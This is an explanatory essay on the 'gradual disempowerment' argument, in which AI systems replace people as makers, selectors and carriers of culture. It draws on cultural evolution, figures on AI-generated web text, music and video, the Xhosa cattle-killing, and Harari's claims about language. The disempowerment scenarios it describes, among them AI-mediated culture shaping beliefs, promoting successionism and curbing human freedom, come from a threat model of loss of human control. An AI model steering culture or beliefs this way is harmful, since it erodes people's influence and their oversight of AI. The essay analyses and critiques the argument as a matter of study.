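# The argument that AI-produced culture gradually disempowers humanity

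## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without AI systems seizing power. The argument about culture starts from the observation that every song, recipe, prayer and political slogan in use today is here because people made it, liked or tolerated it, and taught it to others. If AI systems come to do most of the making, choosing and teaching, cultural change could depend much less on whether it suits people.

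*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave the argument its present form, uses "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as all forms of art and media. The concern therefore includes what people think a good life is and how they raise their children, as well as who will write novels.

### The premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims about social systems in general. For culture alone, the argument runs roughly like this:

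1. Until now, culture has depended on people to create its contents, choose among them and pass them on. This is a historical claim.
2. That dependence kept culture partly tied to human interests, because ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear when those communities failed. This is also a historical claim, and a causal one.
3. AI systems can replace people as makers, selectors and carriers of culture. This is a prediction, though part of it is already observable.
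4. As they do so, the tie weakens, and norms and values move toward whatever those systems and their objectives favour, possibly for good. This is a prediction.
5. Such a change would be a serious loss, even if people went on living comfortably. This is a value judgment.

Few people would dispute that culture has needed human brains. It is harder to establish whether that need has protected people, because there is no culture without people to compare with. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effect hard to appreciate. They claim only that existing social systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they decline to argue that those systems are ethical or just.

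Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will replace people, and they give three reasons why people would let this happen even if nobody wanted the end result. The first is cost. The second is that patience and affection are scarce among humans, while an AI companion can supply them without limit. The third is a network effect, since people lose a lot by staying out of the conversation once much of it runs through AI systems.

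If AI systems favoured exactly what people want, they could take over every role without weakening culture's tie to people. To show that replacement weakens the tie, the argument therefore needs a further claim about what AI systems select for. Kulveit and colleagues also offer a version of the argument that does not need this claim. Even if AI systems aim only to appeal to people, they could test new ideas and images so fast that people have no time to learn to resist the harmful ones.

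The value judgment is the least settled part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues write that the milder outcome, in which AI makes most culture but still makes it for people, is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry that people would be far less able to steer culture. They also concede that culture is harder to judge than the economy, because it does more to shape the preferences people judge it by. Many past societies would have found the modern Western attachment to individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They answer that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects human welfare, which is reasonable but leaves open who defines welfare.

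### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the study of evolution. A *cultural variant* is one version of an idea, practice or work that can be copied and that competes with other versions, such as one of two recipes for apple pie. *Cultural selection* is the process by which some variants spread and others die out, whatever the cause. A quick recipe may replace a slow one because it tastes better or because a supermarket printed it on flour bags, without anyone deciding which should survive.

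A *host* is anything that stores a variant and passes it on. An aunt who knows a recipe by heart and teaches it to her nephews is a host. A cookbook also stores the recipe, but somebody has to open it, cook from it and recommend it. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues class the printing press and the video camera as tools that left humans indispensable. A chatbot that picked up the recipe from the web and suggests it to a million strangers is much closer to the aunt, because it passes the recipe on itself.

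"Alignment" in AI safety usually means that an AI system does what its designers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to social systems, which they call aligned to the degree that the systems give people what they want. *Explicit alignment* comes from deliberate acts, as when parents complain until a school replaces a textbook. *Implicit alignment* is the tendency of a social system to serve people because it cannot run without their work, attention or consent. For example, a village choir that sings dreary music and rehearses at six in the morning will lose its singers, so it has to suit its members to keep going, even if they never vote on how it is run.

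In *relative disempowerment*, people keep or improve what they have, but their share of influence over culture shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and keep in closer touch with each other, but whose cultures are still marginal within the surrounding states. In *absolute disempowerment*, people no longer shape culture at all and may be harmed by it. Perhaps the closest everyday parallel, though not an exact one, is a patient on a closed ward abroad, where the staff set every routine and discuss it in a language the patient cannot follow.

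### Where the argument came from

These ideas are older than today's AI systems. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that passes from brain to brain. He argued that a meme can spread because it is good at spreading, even if it doesn't benefit the person who carries it. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled culture mathematically as a second system of inheritance alongside genes, with its own biases, such as a tendency to copy the majority or prestigious people. They showed how harmful habits can spread through this system. Kulveit and colleagues rely on Boyd and Richerson for the ideas that cultural variants compete and that groups with ruinous customs tend to lose out to other groups.

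In all of this, people did the copying. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who had developed Dawkins's idea in *The Meme Machine* (1999), later proposed that technology was producing a third kind of replicator, after genes and memes. She used the word "temes" for information that machines copy, vary and select for themselves. This is the clearest early version of the idea that something other than a person could be a host, and it came years before language models could hold a conversation.

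The idea that people could lose control gradually has a separate source in AI safety. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes a society that gets steadily better at pursuing whatever it can measure, while the things people care about but cannot easily measure lose ground. In that half of the essay, people lose control without a coup because human reasoning can no longer compete. *Machine Culture*, a 2023 paper by Levin Brinkmann and co-authors, connects cultural evolution with modern AI by describing how recommendation algorithms and generative models change the variation, transmission and selection of culture. The paper mostly describes a change under way and does not forecast disaster.

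Kulveit and colleagues combined these strands in January 2025 and added the claim that culture, the economy and the state can fail together. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on making the replacement seem normal, and a public that thinks it normal will not vote to stop it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a version that July as a position paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position* (2025). Its abstract describes social systems as aligned with human "preferences", where the January abstract used "interests". The new wording matters because people can come to like a change that is bad for them. By October 2026 the argument had reached general news coverage, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

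### How much culture AI makes, and how much of it people take in

Figures on AI-made culture measure either how much of it exists (supply) or how much of it reaches people (consumption). Nearly all of them concern AI as a maker of culture, so they give little information about AI as a selector or carrier of it.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of the supply of AI text in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, ran AI detectors on them and corrected for how often the detectors flag human text or miss AI text. In August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as those of Harvard and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least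 connected, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026 as written with AI. They use the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. Their figure is probably lower because they counted the pages the detector flagged without correcting for those it missed. Their restriction to English cannot explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues find more AI text in English than in other languages.

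Both figures mix old pages with new ones. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Bestvater and colleagues find signs of AI authorship in over a third. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random subset, as Pew Research Center explains in its account of the method. The marketing agency Graphite gets a higher number for articles and listicles. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite ran three detectors on a sample of 55,400 English-language web addresses and found that mainly AI-made pieces reached 48% of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's release, then levelled off at around half from early 2025. The AI-made share of all pages could still rise while the share of new articles stays flat, because each year's output adds to the stock.

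None of these studies measures reading. Graphite also checked which articles rank in Google search and found that only 14% were AI-generated, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). That figure measures what search shows people, which is closer to what they read but not the same. People also read a good deal of AI text in search summaries and chatbot replies, which counts of web pages leave out. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% of US adults said they ever read the AI summaries above search results. Bestvater and colleagues report that 24% of US adults use chatbots daily.

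Sales records allow a tighter comparison for books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, scanned the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text detected as AI-written made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales around launch. Their share of quarterly sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, so the gap at launch doesn't prove lasting reader resistance. None of the novels disclosed whether they contained AI text, so buyers were mostly not making an informed choice about it. The results also don't necessarily apply to all books, because one would expect AI writing to arrive first in self-published romance and fantasy.

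In music, the gap between supply and consumption is much wider. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to its press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Those tracks get 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer, which runs its own detector, found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts. If that rate still held, genuine plays of these tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams. But Deezer also removes the tracks it detects from its recommendations, so the low figure partly reflects the company's policy rather than listeners' taste.

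A later Deezer release, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), provides contrary evidence. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users surveyed in eight countries thought they had none. These are different groups of people, and a single track was enough to be counted in the first figure, but a fair number of listeners evidently have AI music without knowing it.

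Video is the worst measured of the four. *Measured from the feed* (2026) puts the number of AI videos generated in 2026 at 6.2 to 9.5 billion. Its researchers recorded the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's now-discontinued video service, for 54 days, and tracked a running counter on the website of HeyGen, another provider, for 90 days. These two sources account for only about 133 million videos a year. The rest comes from counts published by six other providers, including 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine. The total includes private videos and comes with no count of human-made uploads, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of uploaded videos are AI-made.

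The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and sorted the first 500 videos it was shown. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* and The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* both report that 59% were "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI content. A heading in Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* gives the figure as one in three. The discrepancy is unexplained and both figures come from a single account, so neither deserves much weight. The same test on YouTube Shorts gave 21%. Kapwing also found 278 channels that posted only slop among 15,000 of YouTube's most popular, and RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users* puts their combined views at more than 63 billion. Without a total for the other channels, we can't tell what share of views went to slop.

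Unread pages and unheard songs can still matter. Visokay and colleagues point out that the crawlable web is a main source of training text for language models, so a page that no person ever opens can shape what the next model writes.

### Four positions

People who agree on all these numbers can still expect very different outcomes. Some argue that culture serves people because it depends on them, and that if it could run without them, the main pressure keeping it suited to them would disappear. Others think the danger comes from language, because a system that masters it can shape people's beliefs and the institutions built on language, such as law and religion. A third group disagrees with both and expects human demand, together with AI systems that do what people want, to keep culture human. Others reject the premise that human culture was ever reliably aligned with human interests.

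## The case that culture serves people because it needs them

Cultural selection does not aim at human welfare. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with natural selection, which favours animals that reproduce, whether or not they are content. Most animals still eat and avoid injury, because a starving or maimed animal leaves few offspring. On this view, culture likewise suits people because it has depended on living people to carry it.

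### Two limits on human-carried culture

A cultural variant spreads from person to person only if it offers individuals something. It may be useful, like a method of drying fish, or comforting, like a lullaby. It may also exploit a weakness, as a lottery does, so the need to appeal to individuals protects them only weakly.

The stronger protection works on whole communities. If a custom ruins the people who hold it, they lose out to their neighbours and fewer people are left to teach it. A village can keep up heavy drinking at weddings for centuries, particularly if the weddings also settle feuds, but a custom of eating the seed corn at the feast would probably die out quickly because the village would have nothing to plant. Kulveit and colleagues say that harmful customs usually last only if they also bring some benefit, and they call the protection imperfect. It is also brutal, since it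 works by letting communities fail. Critics who doubt that culture was ever reliably aligned with people dispute how strong this protection was.

Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), an essay based on a talk, illustrates these limits with recipes for Black Forest cake. The recipes compete on taste, local ingredients and, more recently, how well the cake photographs, but no recipe is millions of words long or deadly to the cook.

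Kulveit illustrates how an AI host can loosen such limits with the example of Google's AI, which in May 2024 suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The suggestion came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. A journalist cooked the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited her article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. Human readers could tell that the original post was a joke, but the AI repeated it as cooking advice. The example shows that AI systems can spread things people would not, though people noticed quickly and there was no lasting damage.

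### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The essay's main example of a belief that destroyed its hosts comes from what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. In 1856 a teenage Xhosa girl, Nongqawuse, said the spirits of the dead had told her that if the Xhosa killed their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped planting, the dead would rise and bring healthy new herds. Many Xhosa also hoped to be rid of the British colonists. According to Kulveit, they killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today, and Kulveit's explanation is that it died with the community it destroyed.

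The numbers are fairly well supported. The historian Peires (1987) gives the same two figures in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* and adds that at least another 40,000 people left home in search of food. His cattle figure is rough, because it comes from a colonial official's letter of January 1857, four months before the killing ended. Daily Dispatch (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle.

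Peires also estimates that about 85% of adult men took part. He explains in an earlier article, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986), that he got this figure by comparing the number of men in seven badly affected chiefdoms in January 1857 with the number still at home that December, when most believers had left to look for food.

Kulveit's reading of the case is less certain than the numbers. An epidemic of lungsickness had already killed as many as 100,000 Xhosa cattle, shortly after a lost war in which British troops burned crops and seized herds. Peires calls the epidemic a necessary cause. It never reached the herds of Chief Anta, whose chiefdom was the only Xhosa one to refuse entirely to take part in the cattle-killing. Another historian, J. J. Klaas, argues in eNCA's *Colonial narratives* that the killing was meant to halt the disease. Killing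 cattle is much less strange if they will probably die anyway.

Failed prophecies, as well as starvation, ended the belief. Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for mid-August 1856. Further disappointments followed in November, January and February, and the movement collapsed after the last one in May 1857. Believers could blame each failure on the minority who had kept their cattle, and Peires thinks this delayed the discovery that the prophecies were false. Many of one chief's older councillors had refused to kill their cattle, and they came out of the period well off.

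Believers starved, and the survivors learned from it. If AI systems became the main hosts of culture, a belief that led people to starve could persist after they died. People could still learn when a belief's promise failed, as long as they could see the result and act on it.

The disaster ended one set of instructions but not the tradition that produced them. Four decades before the cattle-killing, the prophet Nxele had told the Xhosa to slaughter their red cattle and destroy their corn, and in the early 1850s the war-doctor Mlanjeni demanded the sacrifice of yellow and dun cattle. According to Peires, the mixture of Xhosa and Christian prophecy behind the cattle-killing remained potent well into the twentieth century.

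Peires notes that the idea of a mass resurrection came partly from Christian missionaries, which supports Kulveit better than anything in the essay. European Christians had held that doctrine for centuries without slaughtering their herds. It became part of a deadly movement when it reached a society with dying cattle, a practice of sacrifice and a sense that ancestors were close at hand. The deaths of 40,000 Xhosa did nothing to weaken the doctrine in Europe, where most of its believers lived.

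### When the main host is another species

Kulveit explains the limit with an idea from epidemiology, the virulence-transmission trade-off. Virulence here means the harm a pathogen does to its host. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, set out the standard version. The number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population without immunity, R₀, is proportional to

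β / (γ + δ)

where β is the rate of transmission, γ the rate of recovery and δ the extra death rate from the disease. A pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host raises β, but it also raises δ, and a dead host usually stops infecting others. If the gain in transmission tails off while deaths keep rising, R₀ peaks at some middling level of harm. Selection then moves the pathogen toward that level, which may be milder or deadlier than where it started.

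Kulveit's examples are COVID-19, which spread well partly because most people survived it, and Ebola, which kills too many hosts too quickly to spread as well. Neither fits well, since, as Kun and colleagues point out, death from COVID-19 does not shorten the infectious period and people can catch Ebola from corpses. They also find the evidence for a trade-off between transmission and virulence thinner than the idea's influence would suggest, because the measured link between the two rests on nine studies and is not statistically significant. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021) is more favourable and lists supporting results from malaria, HIV and several animal diseases. The trade-off is reasonable to expect but has many exceptions.

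The argument depends more on what happens when a pathogen has another host. The myxoma virus causes a mild disease in the Brazilian cottontail, its original host. It killed nearly every European rabbit it infected, which is why Australia used it against them. Its average lethality fell once it was circulating among those rabbits and so depended on them.

Marek's disease of poultry is a closer parallel. It was once rarely lethal. Farmers then began using a vaccine that prevented symptoms but not infection, so vaccinated birds could carry and spread strains that would otherwise have killed them. Unvaccinated birds now die quickly, and their deaths hardly affect the virus because it no longer depends on them. In Kulveit's argument, people are in the position of the unvaccinated birds.

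Theory supports this only in part. *Decomposing parasite fitness reveals the basis of specialization* reviews several models of parasites that specialise in one host and spill over into another. In these models, the main host alone determines virulence, but the predictions for the other host vary from harmless to far too deadly. Alizon (2023) explains in *Predicting the virulence of future emerging zoonotic viruses* that both outcomes are possible because the human immune system may clear a poorly adapted virus within days or may overreact to it lethally.

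Observed cases vary just as widely. The *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* cites median fatality rates of 46.6% for viruses that reached people from bats and 3.5% for those from other primates. Visher and colleagues warn that mild viruses that infect only a few people probably escape notice, so such figures may exaggerate the danger. The high fatality of bat viruses also seems to come from differences in immunity and physiology, which have no obvious counterpart in culture. So even if AI systems are more distant from us than any bat, that may not make the culture they produce more harmful.

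### An invented illustration

Many parasites live in several hosts at once. *The ghost of hosts past* describes how such a parasite can settle at an intermediate virulence that depends on how much each host contributes to transmission. One can treat culture the same way. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the mechanism.

Suppose that each new copy of a cultural variant lands on an AI host with probability *s* and on a human host otherwise. A harmful variant would produce 1.2 new copies per human host, but the harm it does to those hosts reduces this by 40%, to 0.72. It does not harm AI hosts, and each of them produces 1.5 copies. The average number of new copies per host is 0.72(1 − *s*) + 1.5*s*, and the variant spreads when this exceeds 1. A benign variant produces 1.1 copies per human host and 0.9 per AI host.

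| Share of copies landing on AI hosts | Harmful variant | Benign variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 36% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.34 | 0.94 |

The harmful variant starts to spread once *s* passes about 36%, and the benign one starts to shrink once *s* passes 50%. People dislike the harmful variant and suffer from it as much in the bottom row as in the top, but their reactions have less effect on what spreads.

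By the same arithmetic, AI hosts loosen the limit on harm. Without them, the harmful variant starts to die out if it loses more than a sixth of its human-made copies. Once two thirds of copies land on AI hosts, it can hold steady even if every human host dies before passing it on.

The model leaves out a great deal:

- It gives human and AI hosts the same mix of recipients. If AI systems mostly passed things to each other, the harmful variant could grow among them even while they were a small share of all hosts.
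- It ignores learning. People cannot become resistant, switch off an AI system or retrain it.
- It assumes that harm to people never affects AI hosts, although people still run the power stations and replace the broken parts.
- It counts harm only where harm reduces copying. A belief that made people miserable but talkative would look benign.

It also assumes that AI hosts pass on the harmful variant more readily than the benign one, and much of the dispute about the essay is about whether that assumption is justified.

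### Whether indifference is enough

A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that the Xhosa are still here. They number more than nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. The objection only slightly weakens the argument, which depends on the belief having died out, not the people. But it is a fair complaint about the tone, because the essay uses the case to make human extinction seem plausible.

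The same commenter objected, more seriously, that most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa people to carry them. If Kulveit were right, the commenter argued, the world's culture should have evolved to be as incompatible with Xhosa survival as possible, and it plainly hasn't. Another commenter replied that we should expect culture to be neutral toward their survival, since an idea gains nothing from the death of people it does not need.

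But the Xhosa have a protection that humanity would lack, because the ideas that circulate without their involvement still circulate among human beings. A diet that poisoned the Xhosa would poison its other followers too. Shared biology does not protect them from ideas that single out one people, such as a colonial doctrine about who may own land, and those ideas did the Xhosa enormous harm. AI systems do not eat, sleep or raise children, so a culture that circulated mainly among them would not need to be compatible with those activities.

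If AI hosts are indifferent to whether culture harms people, the limit on harm disappears, but harmful culture gains no advantage over benign culture. Suppose that AI hosts in the illustration make 1.2 copies of either variant. The harmful variant still spreads once *s* passes about 58%, but as long as people carry any share of culture, their preferences make the benign one spread faster. Those preferences have less effect as *s* rises, and when it reaches 90%, the harmful variant averages 1.15 copies and the benign one 1.19.

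Harmful culture would need some further cause to prevail. AI systems might favour variants that happen to be bad for people, and whether they do is an empirical question. Culture might also drift. Only a small fraction of the possible ways to run a school suit children, so a long series of changes that nobody checks against children's needs will probably end up outside that fraction. Or people might be in the way of some other goal and be harmed without any hostility towards them, as hedgehogs are when a motorway is built.

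Drift and competition for resources don't require hostility, so a culture that is merely indifferent to people could still disempower them over time. This would be slower and less certain than Kulveit's talk of parasites suggests. Another commenter reached a similar view, arguing that the cultural variants that do best among language models would be whatever the models tend to repeat. These could be arbitrarily strange, and there is no particular reason to expect them to recruit people to serve AI.

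When a reader asked for concrete examples, Kulveit offered several:

- People accept successionism, the view that replacement of humanity by AI would be acceptable or good, and hand over resources.
- People "merge" with AI in ways that leave them as puppets.
- People plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure and stop caring about anything else.
- AI-mediated culture gradually restricts human freedom in the name of preventing harm.
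- An ideology claims to have solved morality and asks for sacrifices toward fairly random ends.

Most of these would do their damage slowly, and some people would dispute that it was damage. The old limits work poorly in such cases, even when only people carry culture. One commenter noted that people can see when a group suffers for adopting a belief, but if the whole world adopts it, they have no other group for comparison. In 1857 the Xhosa could at least compare believers with the neighbours who had kept their cattle.

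### The separate claim about speed

Faster cultural change would remain dangerous even if AI systems tried only to please people. Companies already show two versions of a page to different users and keep the one that gets more clicks. AI systems can both write and test the versions, at far greater scale. Kulveit and colleagues expect more addictive content, more extreme ideologies and the rapid loss of customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests. They call learned resistance to harmful culture "antibodies". Societies took decades to develop this resistance to mass spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and would have to develop it to convincing fake video and very smart propaganda bots while AI kept changing the rest of culture.

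Rapid cultural change is dangerous because a belief's appeal shows at once, while its harm often takes longer to appear. It took thirteen months and a series of missed dates to discredit the cattle-killing. If beliefs catch on in a day but take a year to show their effects, they can go through hundreds of rounds of selection for appeal before the first round of selection for consequences. Visher and colleagues cite an experiment in which more virulent strains of a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* were favoured when uninfected hosts were abundant, as they are at the start of an epidemic. Similarly, a culture that kept producing things nobody had met before might never leave that early stage.

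The weak point is the assumption that resistance cannot also speed up. Spam is an awkward example because software filters did much to contain it. The case that aligned AI would keep culture human rests partly on whether AI advisers could do the same for ideologies. If culture only sped up, it would also still need people to carry it, so a culture that ruined them would still lose its carriers, though later and after a larger disaster.

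*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) predicts that AI will introduce new evolutionary dynamics into culture as well as accelerate existing ones. If so, culture's shift from human to AI hosts is a more serious concern than the acceleration, because culture that changed faster among human hosts would still be limited by its need for people.

### Why people would hand culture over

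The result of the illustration depends entirely on *s*. The available figures on AI-written pages and songs do not measure *s*, so the argument relies on reasons to expect it to rise.

Besides low cost and patient company, AI systems can offer mentoring, therapy and tutoring to people who would otherwise get none, so people may adopt them even where a good human would do better. The network effect could also make using AI a necessity. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that parts of culture may become impossible to enter without an AI intermediary, much as people already need a lawyer to deal with a court. They also list the lack of antibodies as a reason for adoption, since people can't avoid a risk they haven't learned to recognise.

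In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argued that once AI performs surgery better than any human, putting a human in charge will look irresponsible, like letting a child operate on "Take Your Kid to Work Day". In his account, this further pressure could lead even people who love humanity to exclude humans from everything important.

This argument is persuasive for surgery, where outcomes are easy to compare and mistakes can be fatal. It is less persuasive for a wedding speech, which guests may value because the bride's brother wrote it. The pressure should therefore be strongest where culture overlaps with expert services, such as teaching, news and medical advice. That is still a concern, because schools and news also pass on much of what people value.

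### The two end states

In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, AI systems make most films and lessons, choose which ones each person sees, and interpret them for that person. Human authors work for small audiences or supervise AI production. Some write mainly for AI readers, much as video makers already tailor their videos to recommendation algorithms.

The comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America shows that a culture can remain creatively vital while having little influence, but it is less helpful as a forecast. Those cultures became marginal through conquest, loss of land and forced schooling, not because their members gradually came to prefer something more convenient. Their members also live among other humans, with whom they can argue, vote and marry. The Xhosa after 1857 are a similar case. The people and their language survived, but their resistance to the colony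 collapsed and the Cape government gave away almost all their remaining land.

Absolute disempowerment could take two forms. Culture might become too fast and strange for people to understand, so that they no longer contributed to it or benefited from it. Or it might actively harm them, with networks of AI systems using them as a resource in ideological struggles that people could barely follow. *Memetic Capture*, a 2026 policy paper, applies its title term only where people can no longer recognise that AI has displaced them. Kulveit similarly expects disempowerment to feel fine, because culture will supply reasons to welcome it. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because contentment could then be evidence of either harm or its absence.

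Kulveit argues that keeping the economy and the state in human hands would not prevent disempowerment if culture could change what people want. On this account, the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle, which is probably true given Peires's estimate of how many men took part.

But Kulveit thinks successful variants will more likely persuade people to put resources into spreading them through AI systems, and does not expect people to destroy themselves as the Xhosa believers did. A variant that spreads this way still depends on people for money, even if it no longer needs them as carriers, so ruining them would hinder its spread. This limit on harm would disappear completely only if AI systems could also pay for, power and repair themselves without human help. Relative disempowerment could happen in culture alone, but absolute disempowerment probably requires that people also lose their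 place in the economy.

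## The case that command of language gives AI power over beliefs and institutions

In the argument about hosts, people lose their hold on culture when they stop being its main carriers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, best known for *Sapiens*, makes a case that does not depend on this. People could go on repeating every story and attending every service, and still lose control of culture because AI wrote the words. His argument has four steps:

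1. Money, laws, nations and religions exist because many people share the same stories about them.
2. Those stories consist of language.
3. AI can produce language as well as people can, and will soon do it better.
4. AI can therefore change these institutions or create new ones.

The best-known version is Harari's *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay that The Economist published in April 2023. Harari argues that money gets its value from the stories that bankers and finance ministers tell about it, since banknotes are only coloured paper and over 90% of money is just digital information. He thinks rights and gods also exist through stories. AI can write new laws and scriptures, whereas printing presses and radios only spread human ideas. Harari expected AI to imitate human examples at first and then move away from them.

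His 2024 book *Nexus* adds a history of information networks. It presents information mainly as something that connects people, whether or not the information is true. It also treats computers as new members of human networks because they can make decisions and come up with ideas.

Harari made the broadest version of the claim at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI will take over anything made of words (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He applied this to law, books and especially religions founded on a text. An AI system can remember every word of every Jewish book, which no human can do, and Harari asked what happens to such a religion once AI is the greatest expert on its holy book.

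Later that year, he focused more on people's inner lives. InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026) reports a lecture at Oxford in which he compared machine-made thoughts to factory-made furniture and said they were not bad in themselves. He saw the danger as people identifying with their thoughts and so letting machines control who they are. In October, he told a London audience that people who want to stay free must ask what they are "beyond the words", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

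In *HARARI'S 2030s*, the philosopher Žižek (2026) accepts the premise that language is becoming independent of the people who used it, but he disputes Harari's forecast. He expects the world of 2030 to be as unrecognisable to people who share Harari's vision as to everyone else.

### A skilled author or a missing carrier

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require AI to write well, as long as AI systems become the main way culture is carried and spread. Harari's argument would hold even if only people spread what AI wrote. He cites QAnon, whose followers collected anonymous posts and interpreted them as a sacred text. As far as anyone knows, people wrote those posts, but Harari expects cults to form around texts written by AI.

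This danger is nearer than the one from AI hosts, because it only requires people to read or hear what AI produces. But it is more limited in one respect, because a cult with an AI prophet would still need human followers, as the Xhosa prophecies did, and could die out by ruining them.

### Words and the standing to use them

The last step of Harari's argument is the weakest, because writing an institution's words is different from having the authority to issue them. The philosopher J. L. Austin gave an example in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). A man walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle against it and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. He has used the right words and the right bottle, but the ship does not take that name, because nobody had appointed him to name it.

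Anyone can write a flawless announcement of a new interest rate, but it has no force unless the central bank issues it. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The decisions looked real, but the other side could not find them, and the judge fined the lawyers.

Harari's account of Judaism omits the question of who has the right to decide what the texts mean. He told the Davos audience that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and to people only because they learn those words. But in a famous story from the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer argues alone against his colleagues about the purity of an oven, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. The others overrule the voice, on the grounds that the Torah is not in heaven and the majority decides. An AI system that knew every Jewish text would know more of them than Rabbi Eliezer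 did, but the majority could still outvote it. Harari makes a similar point in *Nexus*, where he argues that believers hoped a fixed holy book would free them from fallible human authorities, but somebody had to choose its contents and interpret them, so power went to rabbis and churches.

AI systems could gain standing, though. Harari ended his Davos speech by asking leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. He said that bots have acted as persons on social media for at least a decade, and that in ten years it will be too late to decide whether AI should do the same in markets, courts and churches.

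AI can also gain power over legal decisions without anyone granting it standing. If a judge signs a ruling drafted by AI, that ruling has full legal force. How much power AI gains this way depends on how readily judges defer to its drafts.

Harari's first step also overstates how much institutions depend on belief. Rituals, social ties and fines can keep an institution going after people stop believing its story. A British taxpayer who decides that the pound is a fiction will still need pounds by 31 January, because the tax office accepts nothing else and penalises late payment. Certain Jewish prayers require ten adults to be present, and some of the ten may believe very little and come for the company.

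On enforcement, Harari grants that soldiers and engineers change the world by acting, but says that somebody must first persuade thousands of strangers to form an army. This is true, and police officers and tax inspectors also need reasons to turn up for work. But an army or a currency keeps going from day to day largely because of what each person expects the others to do. A shopkeeper takes banknotes because the wholesaler will take them, so persuading one shopkeeper that money is only a story would change nothing. AI would have to change many people's beliefs at about the same time, and they would have to notice the change in each other.

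### AI in churches and temples

In June 2023, more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in the Bavarian town of Fürth that ChatGPT had almost entirely written. Avatars on a screen preached and led the prayers. It was a one-off event that drew many people out of curiosity, so it is weak evidence of what a congregation would accept every Sunday.

Better evidence comes from temples. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) compared robot and human preachers at a Buddhist temple that had recently installed a robot, and then at a Taoist temple where the researchers randomly assigned people to a robot or a human. At both temples, worshippers found the robot less credible, and their religious commitment was lower after its sermons. A further online experiment suggested that preachers need to seem to have a mind.

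These results concern machines that people can see preaching. A priest who reads out a sermon written by ChatGPT still has a priest's credibility, and the congregation may never find out. AI is therefore more likely to gain influence in established religions by writing for clergy than by preaching itself.

The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who questioned Harari on stage at Davos, objected more broadly that people value the struggle behind a human achievement. She said they would admire Usain Bolt more than a robot that outran him, and suggested that the same might hold for authors. Harari replied by asking whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a life story or an AI system with better advice.

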